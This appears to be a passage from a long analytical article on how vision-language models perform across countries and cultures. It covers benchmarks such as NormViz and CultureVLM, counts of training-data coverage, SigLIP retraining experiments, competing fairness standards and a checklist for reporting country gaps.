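Newer models also struggle to label NormViz's paired pictures of behaviour as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. To find out whether the models failed to see the behaviour or failed to judge it, Yerukola and colleagues added a written description of each picture, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. They then tested the models on the description alone. The scores are again the share of pairs in which a model judged both pictures correctly.

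| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

The models did best without the picture, as they did in ValueGround's text-only control. Even then, GPT-5.2 got more than half of the pairs wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with judging behaviour by local norms than with seeing it. That is plausible, but the test doesn't fully separate the two, and the researchers describe their figures as generous upper bounds. The descriptions came from the prompts used to generate or retrieve the pictures, so they single out the detail that matters. Some of the improvement may come from that hint rather than from making up for poor vision.

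The remaining errors may not all come from missing knowledge either, since "meaningful" and "neutral" can be hard to tell apart. Local annotators chose the labels, but no second group took the finished test to provide a human score for comparison.

Scoring pairs prevents a model from scoring well by giving a default answer, because the two pictures in a pair always have different labels. PaliGemma 2 3B, for example, scored zero, and its results for the three labels almost exactly match those of a model that answers "meaningful" every time. Among stronger models, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of about 60 for both meaningful and neutral behaviour but only 18 for offensive behaviour.

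Yerukola and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL 4B on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations, leaving out the norms used in the test. Its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. It gained 15 to 25 points in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and 8 to 11 in Europe, but lost 11.5 in Argentina. These gains may not mean that the model learned about the countries where it had been weakest.

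The training probably taught the model to stop answering "meaningful" so often. Its F1 score rose from 41 to 63 for neutral behaviour and from 12 to 30 for offensive behaviour, but hardly changed for meaningful behaviour. In a smaller experiment, training on the norms in the test improved the score by only 0.7 points more than training on other norms, and by 2.2 points more for the larger 8B model. If missing facts had been the main problem, supplying them should have helped much more. Countries with many neutral or offensive pictures would gain most from a change in the model's default guess. Comparing how often it gave each answer for Kenya, India and Argentina before and after training would show how much of the regional improvement came from that change.

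## Testing whether training data explains the gap

When a model knows less about one country than another, researchers usually blame its training data, but few check. *CultureVLM*, for example, attributes models' weaker results on Asia and Africa partly to a scarcity of digitised English material about those regions, but does not count that material. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) write in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that the link between skewed data and biased models has largely been "an assumption rather than a measurement".

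OpenAI and Google don't release the training data for GPT-4o or Gemini, so researchers count public collections of web pictures and assume that the private ones are similar. Even a perfect count of the web would not show what a model learned from. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes deliberately sampling prominent things more heavily than rare ones to train that open model. A country whose dishes and landmarks are mostly obscure could therefore have an even smaller share of the training data than of the web.

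### Counting countries in captions

Coverage is easiest to estimate from captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took up to a million captions for each of 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, beaches and flags, from each of three public collections with English captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted any place names from each caption. A program then looked up the names in GeoNames, a database of places, and gave Gemini the closest matches so it could choose the country. "Cambridge" could therefore count for Britain or the United States, depending on the rest of the caption.

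The team also checked that each picture showed the object, because a caption that mentions a house may accompany a portrait of its owners. To do this, they trained a classifier on about 500 pictures per object, which crowd workers had labelled. On 5,000 real captions that the team had labelled by hand, the country labels had a precision of 91% and a recall of 93%. On Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, precision was 95% and recall was 91%, so the method doesn't seem to overlook such countries, at least in clean text.

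The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48% of the pictures that the method could locate. African countries supplied 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three collections.

These shares exclude the 55 to 58% of captions, depending on the collection, that did not indicate a place. In Re-LAION, the largest collection, 20% of captions for flags lacked this information, compared with 85% for living rooms. If Americans rarely mention that their living room is in America, the true American share is higher than the study's estimate. Basu and colleagues also left out food and festivals because these differ too much between cultures. Their counts therefore measure coverage of ordinary scenery and objects, while most cultural benchmarks test the subjects they omitted.

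South America's share was much higher in Spanish captions (26.4%) than in English ones (1.8%). How much the Spanish captions help a model depends on how many of them it is trained on. With one Spanish caption for every ten English ones, South America's combined share would be only 4%.

Across the three collections, the number of pictures from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with its total GDP. For Re-LAION alone, the correlation was 0.84 with total GDP, but only 0.26 with population and 0.22 with GDP per person. These figures are hard to reconcile if all countries have similar weight, because GDP is population times GDP per person. They make sense if the team correlated raw totals, because the United States, with the largest economy and the most pictures, would then largely determine the result. In that case, the 0.82 correlation would be weak evidence about differences between smaller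 economies.

A large set of pictures can also be repetitive. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all the pictures in a set are identical and equals the number of pictures if they have nothing in common. In Re-LAION, the correlation between variety and the number of pictures was only 0.54. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because most of Norway's pictures showed mountains, views and bridges. Adding thousands of fjord pictures would increase Norway's total but wouldn't help a model answer a question about Norwegian weddings.

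### Errors from matching names

Girrbach and colleagues counted countries more simply, in the LAION-400M collection. Their program searched the captions of 376 million pictures for each country's name, adjective and common synonyms. A second program detected people in the pictures.

| Country | Captions naming it | Rank | Share of those pictures showing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,779,961 | 1 | 24% |
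| France | 1,713,622 | 2 | 27% |
| United States | 1,674,653 | 3 | 36% |
| India | 1,591,710 | 4 | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 662,397 | 11 | 37% |

The audit's counts give France 2.6 times Britain's coverage in a collection of mostly English captions, whereas in the caption study the United States and Britain came first and second in all three English collections. Some of the difference may be real, because the audit covered pictures of everything and the caption study covered only 20 objects. But the audit's method would miss "an apartment in Chicago", which names no country, and it may count china cups as pictures of China and French bulldogs as pictures of France. The small share of Chinese and French pictures with people in them is consistent with such miscounting, though it doesn't prove it.

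Basu and colleagues tested a version of name-matching that searched for every place in GeoNames. It recovered only 28% of the countries in their hand-labelled captions. In another test, they inserted the names of 57,000 places around the world into captions. The method's precision on these was 24%, because many places share their names with common words or with places elsewhere.

### Why coverage and accuracy can rise together

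Even when the counts are good, a finding that models do better on countries with more coverage could be due to wealth rather than coverage. People in richer countries may take sharper photographs, and the web documents their customs more fully, which helps question writers check their answers. The CulturalVQA team also found that question writers are easier to recruit in some countries than in others. These differences can make a rich country's questions clearer or easier even if the model knows no more about that country. If wealth has a correlation of 0.8 with both coverage and question easiness, then coverage and easiness will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, even with no other link between them.

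CVQA's similar scores for personal photographs and web images don't rule out these other effects of wealth. A regression can try to separate coverage from question difficulty and language:

log-odds of model accuracy = a + b × log(coverage) + c × log-odds of human reference score + d × language + error

The human reference score is a proxy for difficulty. The language variable could be the model's score on general questions in the country's language, or simply 1 for English-speaking countries and 0 for others. If coverage matters, b should be above zero after controlling for difficulty and language.

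CulturalVQA has only 11 countries, too few to reliably detect any but a strong effect of coverage. Estimating four coefficients leaves seven degrees of freedom. The chance of detecting the effect would reach 80% only if, after allowing for the other factors, the true correlation between coverage and accuracy were about 0.8. With CVQA's 39 groups, the required correlation falls to about 0.45, though it would be somewhat higher in practice because several of the groups are from the same country.

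Adding wealth to the regression makes b even harder to estimate, because wealth and coverage are strongly correlated. If their correlation is 0.82, the margin of error for b grows by a factor of about 1.75, as it would with a third as many countries. Testing more models on the same countries would not help much, since each country still has only one level of coverage and one set of questions. With 11 countries, a regression could rule out only very large effects, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter.

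### Comparing common and rare subjects

There are far more subjects than countries, so comparing subjects gives an analyst many more data points. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for text-only models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents.

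Picture questions show a similar pattern. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known the subject of each question was. Its system, which looks up information before answering, got 74% right for subjects with over 10,000 views, 66% for those with 1,000 to 10,000, 54% for those with 100 to 1,000, and 41% for those with fewer than 100. Accuracy fell by about 11 points for each tenfold drop in views. Page views measure readers' interest rather than training data, but they don't depend on which questions models get wrong.

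*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring training data. Its 3,500 questions ask a model to name what a picture shows, and a general answer such as "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. The best model in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.4% of them right. The team graded the difficulty of each candidate question by how many of five leading models answered it correctly. They also looked up how often each answer appears in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of captioned pictures. The answers to easy questions were mostly common terms, and the harder groups of questions had progressively rarer answers.

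Zhou and colleagues had people recheck every question that all five models had failed, and they conclude that the difficulty comes from scarce knowledge rather than from unclear pictures or faulty labels. Still, rare things may also be harder to tell apart, as with two similar species of beetle, and a term's frequency is only a rough guide to the number of useful pictures. The study makes it more plausible that low coverage causes errors, but it has no results by country.

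The same method could be applied within countries. Comparing well-covered and poorly covered Nigerian dishes, for example, holds the country's wealth constant, as well as the question writer if one person wrote all the questions. The result could also be used to estimate how large a gap between countries to expect from coverage alone. If accuracy rises by 11 points for each tenfold increase in coverage, and Brazilian subjects have ten times the coverage of Nigerian ones, the expected gap is about 11 points. If the actual gap were 33 points, coverage would leave 22 unexplained. Researchers would still need people's scores on each question, because a rare dish may be unfamiliar to Nigerians as well.

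Girrbach and colleagues found that a model's gender associations can closely follow its training data. For 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the pictures captioned with each word showed women rather than men. This predicted 57 to 71% of the variation in how strongly CLIP, trained on the same pictures, associated the words with women or men. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. An analyst could run a similar test for countries by checking whether a model assigns a dish such as plov to the country mentioned most often in the dish's training captions.

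### Training with and without an English filter

The strongest evidence comes from retraining a model on different data. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Filter* with SigLIP, which matches pictures with text, as CLIP does. Developers use SigLIP to process pictures in multimodal models, though it doesn't answer questions by itself.

Developers often keep only pictures with English captions. Pouget and colleagues trained one version of SigLIP that way, a second on pictures with captions in all languages, and a third on the second version's pictures with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version on 10 billion examples, three times from different random starting points. The table shows average accuracy.

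| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Removing the filter and translating the captions raised accuracy on all three international tests and lowered it on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly Western. All these differences were statistically significant. The models and test questions were otherwise the same, so differences in difficulty between countries can't explain why accuracy rose on some tests and fell on another. On the household photographs, accuracy fell for North America and Europe and rose for regions such as Africa and South America.

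Most of the gain on landmarks and household objects appeared only after the captions were translated into English. The test labels were in English, so a model that had seen Brazilian landmarks with Portuguese captions could recognise them and still fail to match them to their English names. Training data therefore has to cover a subject in a form the model can use when asked about it.

The gains were modest for such a large change in the data. With English-only data, the model named 29.9% of the objects from households with the lowest incomes and 62.4% from those with the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points, so the English-only filter accounts for about a sixth of the original gap. The rest could also come from the data, because the web has fewer pictures of poor homes in any language, or from the test, which matches household objects from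 around the world to ImageNet's categories.

Results by language also suggest limits to what removing a filter can do. On MaRVL, accuracy improved for concepts from speakers of Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but hardly changed for Tamil and Swahili. One possible reason is that the web contains little in those two languages for the filter to remove.

Even an exact count of the training data from each country can be misleading, because the order of the data can also affect accuracy. Pouget and colleagues trained several models on five parts translated global data and one part English data. Accuracy on landmarks was 49.7% when they mixed the two throughout training, but 45.9% when they used the English data last, even though both models had the same coverage of every country. Developers usually finish training on a smaller, selected set of data, so that set's contents may affect accuracy more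 than its size suggests.

The choice of test can hide the effect. On XM3600, a set of pictures from 36 language regions, the three versions matched pictures to English captions about equally well. Pouget and colleagues found that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries, and that 12% of those from the Arab world showed cars.

### Increasing the amount of data

*No Filter* changed the mix of countries in the data but not the amount of training. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) kept the mix about the same and changed the number of different examples. It compared SigLIP models trained on 100 billion different examples with models that went ten times through a random tenth of them. A country with a 0.01% share would have 10 million different examples in the large set and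 1 million in the small one.

The large training set hardly improved results on standard Western tests. Gains on international tests were statistically significant but uneven. The largest model became 5.4 points better at identifying the country of a Dollar Street photograph, but only 1.2 points better at naming the object in it. On ImageNet, it improved by 0.7 points. More data mainly helped the model tell places apart, which does not show that it understands what people there do.

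Wang and colleagues also raised the shares of seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, to 1% of the data each, from starting shares of 0.001% to 0.267%. This improved results in those languages and on the international tests, with little loss elsewhere. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing coverage directly, although it added material by language rather than by country.

By contrast, results on the international tests fell when the team used CLIP to filter for quality, keeping the 5 billion pairs in which picture and caption matched best. This filter also kept only English captions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of language. Pouget and colleagues had applied the same quality filter to both their English and their global data, removing about 60% of it, and the global data kept its advantage on international tests.

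### CultureVLM's training experiment

CultureVLM tested whether models could answer questions about a culture, which the SigLIP experiments didn't do. It gave existing multimodal models extra training on about 197,000 questions covering 188 countries. GPT-4o extracted cultural concepts from Wikipedia and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. For each concept in the test, CultureVLM used one picture from Google Images for testing and four others for training.

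Before the extra training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 63.3% on the Americas, 55.6% on Africa and 53.8% on Asia. Afterwards it scored between 90.6% and 91.9% on every continent. The gap between the Americas and Asia also fell in log-odds, from 0.39 to 0.04, so it didn't shrink merely because scores were close to 100%.

This is weak evidence that missing data caused the gap, because the training set contained every concept in the test, and almost any gap would close if a model were trained on the answers. *CultureVLM* also describes a more informative experiment, which trained separate copies of LLaVA, each on data from one continent. The table shows their accuracy at recognising what is in a picture. The original model scored 51% on these questions across all continents.

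| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8% | 72.7% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Asia | 75.8% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Europe | 77.6% | 75.6% | 86.9% | 75.6% |
| Americas | 75.4% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 86.0% |

Each copy did best on the continent it had trained on. The African copy scored 10 points higher than the Asian copy on questions about Africa and 16 points lower on questions about Asia. Both answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the reversal. Training on particular concepts makes a model better at recognising them in new pictures.

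But most of the improvement presumably came from learning how to handle this kind of question, including how GPT-4o tends to write the right and wrong options. The copy trained on Asia scored 76% on Africa, far above the original model's 51% average, without having trained on African concepts. Cutting the training material to 5% also lowered accuracy only slightly. As with NormViz, an improvement after training is weak evidence that missing facts had been the problem.

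LLaVA also improved by an average of 7% on CVQA, whose questions people had written independently. This suggests that it learned more from the training than how to imitate GPT-4o. A developer could test whether low coverage causes a particular gap, such as one between Kenya and Brazil, by training one copy of a model on extra Kenyan material and another on the same amount of Brazilian material, then testing both on questions written by people from the two countries. If the Kenyan copy gained more on Kenya than the Brazilian copy did, including on subjects absent from the extra material, general practice at answering questions could not explain the difference. The size of that difference would indicate how much of the gap more data could close.

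## Deciding what counts as unfair and how to report it

Whether a country gap is unfair depends on what a developer owes people in each country, even when we know how much of the gap comes from the model. People who disagree about what is owed can pick different countries as the worst served from the same scores.

### Four standards applied to three countries

The table shows invented results for one model. The last column assumes that the model is as accurate on users' questions as on the test.

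| Country | Model accuracy | Human reference score | Shortfall | Users' questions per month | Wrong answers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 8 points | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| B | 62% | 88% | 26 points | 2 million | 0.76 million |
| C | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 20 million | 5 million |

If fairness means equal accuracy everywhere, the model serves country A worst. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) formalizes this standard for languages as "multilingual accuracy parity", meaning equal accuracy in every language, and describes it as impossible to achieve in practice. The standard also ignores differences between the countries' questions. People in A get only 58% on their own test, so many of its questions are probably obscure or have no clear answer, and it would be odd to demand 75% from the model.

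If a fair model is one that trails local people by the same margin in every country, B is the worst served and A becomes the best. This standard accounts for some countries' questions being harder, but it needs good human scores, which few benchmarks have. It also works less well once models overtake people. A model that beats local people by 2 points in one country and by 10 in another would count as unfair to the first country, even though it outperforms people there.

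A minimum score divides countries into those that pass and those that fail, without ranking them. With a minimum of 65%, A and B fail. At 55% only A fails, and at 80% every country fails. The right minimum depends on what the model is for, since an app that reads medicine labels needs a higher one than a museum guide app. Developers should set the minimum before they see the scores, because afterwards they could easily choose one that the model already meets.

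C is the worst served if the standard is harm to actual users, because it gets more than six times as many wrong answers as B. Raising C's accuracy by 1 point would prevent 200,000 wrong answers a month, as many as raising A's by 20 points. But this standard nearly always favours large countries. It can also reward developers for neglecting a country, since people in A may use the model so little because its answers are bad. A more careful version would weight each error by its consequences, since a misread medicine label matters more than a misnamed soup.

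A developer could meet either of the two equality standards without helping anyone. Lowering B and C to 50% would give equal accuracy, and lowering A to 32% and C to 59% would give equal shortfalls. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They attribute it to measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, and propose minimum levels instead. Developers are unlikely to level down on purpose, but they can do it by accident if they choose between two versions of a model by the size of the gap. For example, a version that scores 48%, 55% and 60% has less than half the gap of the one in the table but is worse for all three countries.

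Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, where a loss for one group brings no gain to anyone else. Some losses for well-served countries are instead part of a trade-off. When Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP on global data, accuracy on household photographs fell for North America and Europe and rose for Africa and South America. Reasonable people can differ on whether that trade-off was worth making.

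For a general-purpose model, the most defensible policy is probably to bring every country up to a minimum level of performance first, then work wherever the most users would benefit. Measuring how far the model falls short of human scores can help set a realistic minimum for countries like A.

Reporting error rates instead of success rates can also change how unfair a model looks. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that error rates are more directly related to harm, and that readers tend to overlook differences between numbers near 100%. On the BLEnD questions, GPT-4.1 scored 95% for the United States and 80% for Azerbaijan, a gap of 15 points. Its error rates were therefore 5% and 20%, so it was wrong four times as often about Azerbaijan.

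### Two ways to be wrong

An analyst who calls every gap bias will sometimes blame a model for a bad test. On NormAd, models lost marks for answering that it was acceptable for a Peruvian guest to thank a host, because of a rule they weren't given. A critic could have mistaken this for ignorance of Peru. Attributing every gap to hard questions is also a mistake, because it can hide real weaknesses. InternVL's low score on Ethiopia reflects one, since GPT-4o's score dropped far less on the same questions.

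These errors cause different harms. A false accusation can damage a developer's reputation and waste money on training data that the model didn't need. A false excuse leaves people with wrong answers, and the problem tends to last because nobody collects new data to fix a gap they consider fair.

How much evidence is enough therefore depends on what someone intends to do with it. Suppose that leaving a real weakness alone does four times as much harm as collecting unnecessary training material. Collecting the material is then worthwhile once the chance that the weakness is real exceeds 20%, the point where the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Publishing a claim that the model is biased requires a much higher probability. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated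 in advance and account for everything else that could affect the results. They consider most well-known evaluations of disparities exploratory. Most country comparisons of multimodal models are also exploratory.

The claim that a gap comes from harder questions needs evidence, just as a claim of bias does. The possibility that the Nigerian questions are harder, for example, is a reason to collect human scores rather than dismiss the gap. Even if they prove harder, the gap can still be unfair, because if Nigerians really ask such questions, they get wrong answers whatever the cause.

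### When to remove a question

Deleting questions until two countries' scores match always closes the gap, but it doesn't change the model. People may be tempted to do this once they suspect that one country's questions are too hard. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right for one country and 50 of 100 for another. Deleting 29 of the questions it got wrong for the second country leaves 50 out of 71, or 70%.

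Deleting questions by statistical rule can have the same effect less visibly. If a model has learned little about Kenyan festivals but does well on other Kenyan subjects, festival questions will be unusually hard for it. A rule that removes questions with differential item functioning (DIF), regardless of whether the difference is unfair, will remove them and leave a test of the subjects on which the model already does well.

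Barocas and colleagues describe a similar danger in tests of face detection. Poor lighting lowers accuracy more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit pictures, perhaps to make the comparison fair, will miss part of the disparity.

Removing a question is right when it is faulty for every test-taker, for example because the answer key is wrong, the picture doesn't show what the question asks about, or the answer depends on information the test-taker doesn't have. People from the country should judge this without seeing which questions the model missed, and the report should list the removed questions and the scores before and after removal.

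Rebalancing subjects is more defensible than deletion, but it needs a reason other than the scores. Suppose a model answers 80% of food questions and 40% of ritual questions correctly for each of two countries. If food makes up three-quarters of the first country's test and one-quarter of the second's, the model scores 70% for the first country and 50% for the second. Weighting the subjects equally brings both scores to 60%, which correctly shows that the model has no country gap within either subject. But if people in the second country mostly ask about rituals, 50% is a better estimate of the accuracy they experience. A report can give both figures and explain what each is for.

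### Who a country score speaks for

Most of these calculations treat a country as if it had one culture, which researchers know is a simplification. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) found that, of 57 papers on culture in language technology, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture and about 37% described their own choice of proxy as limited or too coarse. *CultureMINE* (2026), a larger survey, found that 72.8% of papers mainly used language, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used anything else. Language is no better as a proxy, since a test in Spanish covers both Mexico and Spain, and one in Hindi leaves out most of southern India.

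*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises benchmarks that treat national borders as cultural ones. Its examples include SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and LLM-GLOBE, which equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. The paper also criticises BLEnD for relying on national groups, but credits it with combining comparisons within and between countries.

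*Common to Whom?* shows how much regional variation a national label can hide. Five people from each of five Indian regions answered 611 questions about everyday life, and an answer counted as a region's if at least four of its five people gave it. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but they shared the same answer on only 52 of these (39.4%). The paper concludes that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. This is somewhat too strong, since any two regions agreed 60 to 68% of the time, and "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. Five people recruited online, who probably speak better English than most of their neighbours, are also a poor sample of a region of hundreds of millions. But they may well be more alike than Indians in general, in which case the study understates the differences.

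Only 2 of the 109 questions about festivals and rituals (1.8%) had one answer for all of India, compared with 22.6% of those about traffic and transport. A test of India that kept only questions with a single national answer would therefore have a lot about traffic and almost nothing about festivals. Requiring agreement only within each region also removes more questions in some places than in others. West India had an agreed answer to 69% of the 515 questions that the study kept, compared with 54% for East India.

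A model can also treat regions unequally even when it is about equally accurate on all of them. When the questions named a region, the eight models gave fully correct answers about equally often for all five regions, with differences of 3 to 5 points. But when the questions didn't name a region, the models favoured North and Central Indian customs. A user in Kolkata who asks about "our" wedding customs may therefore get an answer about Delhi's customs, even if the model would have answered correctly had the question named the region.

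A country score can hide poor results for a minority. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every case in the first group right and every case in the second wrong is 90% accurate. The same could happen with a national test that has ten questions about an indigenous people. Reporting the minority's score separately helps only if there are enough questions. With ten questions, even a score of zero has a 95% confidence interval that reaches 28%.

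Diasporas fit no country's test well. A Turkish family in Berlin may keep customs that people in Ankara have dropped and mix them with German ones, so neither the Turkish nor the German score describes how well a model serves them. Diasporas also complicate the choice of who writes the test questions. Someone who left Turkey thirty years ago is easy to recruit through a university abroad but may write about the country as it was then.

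Who writes a benchmark determines which parts of a culture a model can lose marks on. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 benchmarks by Wu and colleagues, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. In two projects he describes, HESEIA and SAFARI, designing the data with communities changed which stereotypes and harms it covered. So researchers should involve local people before the list of subjects is final, not just hire them to fill in answers. But Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting data can place an extra burden on already disadvantaged groups, and that some people may not want their group evaluated at all.

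### When both groups are right

Two groups can also disagree about the same picture without either being wrong. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark for studying such cases. It has 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese, each paired with a question of judgment rather than fact. A typical subject is convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in mainland China with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered the questions on a five-point scale.

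Raters within each group were consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups correctly recognised which culture the pictures belonged to, so the disagreement came from how they judged the pictures.

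The study doesn't show that American and Chinese tastes are generally unrelated. Lee and colleagues chose many of the questions because they expected the groups to disagree, and on 266 of the 626 pictures both groups still gave clearly high or clearly low ratings. With only ten annotators, individual taste could also have affected the results. A small check with 30 pairs of real photographs found the same kind of disagreement, but less of it. The study is best read as showing that careful annotators can agree within each group even when the two groups disagree with each other.

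A single answer key is unreliable for questions of judgment when groups disagree. Suppose American annotators rate a meal 2 and Chinese annotators rate it 4. Averaging gives a key of 3, which neither group chose, and a model that answers 3 gets full marks despite being a point off for both groups. A majority vote is no better, because the result depends on how many annotators of each nationality the researchers hired. A question about a dish's name can still have one key (or a list of accepted names), but a question about whether the dish suits a celebration needs a key for each group.

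The same problem arises when an AI model does the marking. Lee and colleagues had six models rate the pictures, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-Flash. On American pictures, the models' ratings differed from the American annotators' by an average of 0.87 points and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.10. On Chinese pictures, they differed from the American annotators' by 1.83 and from the Chinese annotators' by 0.94.

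Much of this pattern comes from leniency. The models gave ratings of 1 or 2 in only 6 to 16% of cases, so their ratings were closer to those of whichever group liked a picture more. Telling a model to answer as an American helped, but on pictures that the Americans had rated 2 or lower, it still gave a 1 or 2 at most 27% of the time. Lee and colleagues interpret the remaining lean towards the Chinese ratings as a cultural default separate from leniency. That may be right, but leniency could also explain some of it, since the models still didn't give most of the low ratings. Models from Chinese developers leaned only slightly further towards the Chinese ratings than American models did.

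Lee and colleagues advise reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, which is also good advice for country gaps. In *Common to Whom?*, Gemini 3 Flash marked the models' answers and agreed with human markers on 87 to 88% of a sample of 200, leaving about 25 disagreements. If each region supplied 40 of the answers and all the disagreements concerned one region, the judge would have agreed with people on only about 15 of that region's 40. Reporting a separate agreement rate for each region would show whether this had happened.

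### Testing the system people use

A fair test of a model may still miss what happens in a product. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied image generators from OpenAI and Google that rewrite a user's request before drawing, usually without showing the user the new text. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, they gave both the original and the rewritten requests to two open generators that don't rewrite requests. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten requests.

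The experiment covered four English-speaking settings, with an additional case study of Switzerland. Some stereotypes appeared without any rewriting, as when the open generators produced bindis and dhotis for India from the original requests. Still, the experiment shows that a layer around a model can add bias that a test of the model alone would miss.

Products that answer questions about pictures also have layers around the model. They may shrink a photograph until a Thai shop sign becomes unreadable, translate the question, search the web in English or add hidden instructions. Barocas and colleagues note that testing the whole system makes it easier to find disparities that will harm people, while testing its parts makes it easier to find the cause. It therefore makes sense to test the product first, then repeat the questions on the model alone. If the gap appears only in the product,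 more training data about the country won't fix it.

Outsiders can do this through a product's ordinary interface, but developers could do it more easily before release. Their main published results on images don't show how well models handle pictures from different countries. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, and the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an overall score for reading charts. A table with 200 questions for each of 30 countries would need only 6,000 questions per release and would reveal the largest failures, even with margins of error of about 7 points.

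### A reporting checklist

A report on a country gap should let readers judge whether the gap is real and whose problem it is. Human scores and a description of the authors would be the most useful additions to current practice.

- State which product or model you tested, on what date, with what instructions, and whether it could search the web.
- Say who wrote and checked each country's questions, how many people there were, where they live, and which regions or minorities are missing.
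- Give the number of questions for each country and a confidence interval for the gap that allows for shared pictures and authors.
- Put the human reference score next to the model's score, using the same questions and the same marking.
- Report error rates as well as accuracy, and count unreadable replies separately.
- Show which wrong answers the model gave most often, so that readers can spot a default guess.
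- If a model did the marking, report how often it agreed with people from each country.
- List every question you removed, the reason, and the scores with and without it.
- Name the standard of fairness you used, and say whether you chose it before seeing the results.
- Say which explanations you tested and which remain open.

The wording of the conclusion should match this evidence. The following examples are about an invented model.

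A strong claim could read: "The model answered 55% of 400 Kenyan questions and 74% of 400 Brazilian questions correctly, a gap of 19 points with a margin of error of 8 points. People in each country scored about 85% on their own country's questions, marked the same way, and three other models had gaps of less than 5 points. The model is weaker on Kenya and scores below the 70% minimum we set before testing, so we consider this a cultural bias." The word "bias" is justified because the claim includes evidence of a weakness in the model and the standard that the model fails.

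If there were less evidence for the same gap, a moderate claim would be suitable: "The model scored 19 points lower on Kenya than on Brazil, while Kenyans scored 6 points lower than Brazilians on their own country's questions. The model is probably weaker on Kenya, but different people wrote the two sets of questions, and we did not test other models."

An unsupported claim would be: "The model scored 55% for Kenya and 74% for Brazil, which shows that it is biased against African cultures." It gives no human scores or margin of error, and it generalizes from Kenya to all of Africa. Those two scores alone would support a narrower claim: "The model scored lower on our Kenyan questions than on our Brazilian ones, and we don't yet know why."
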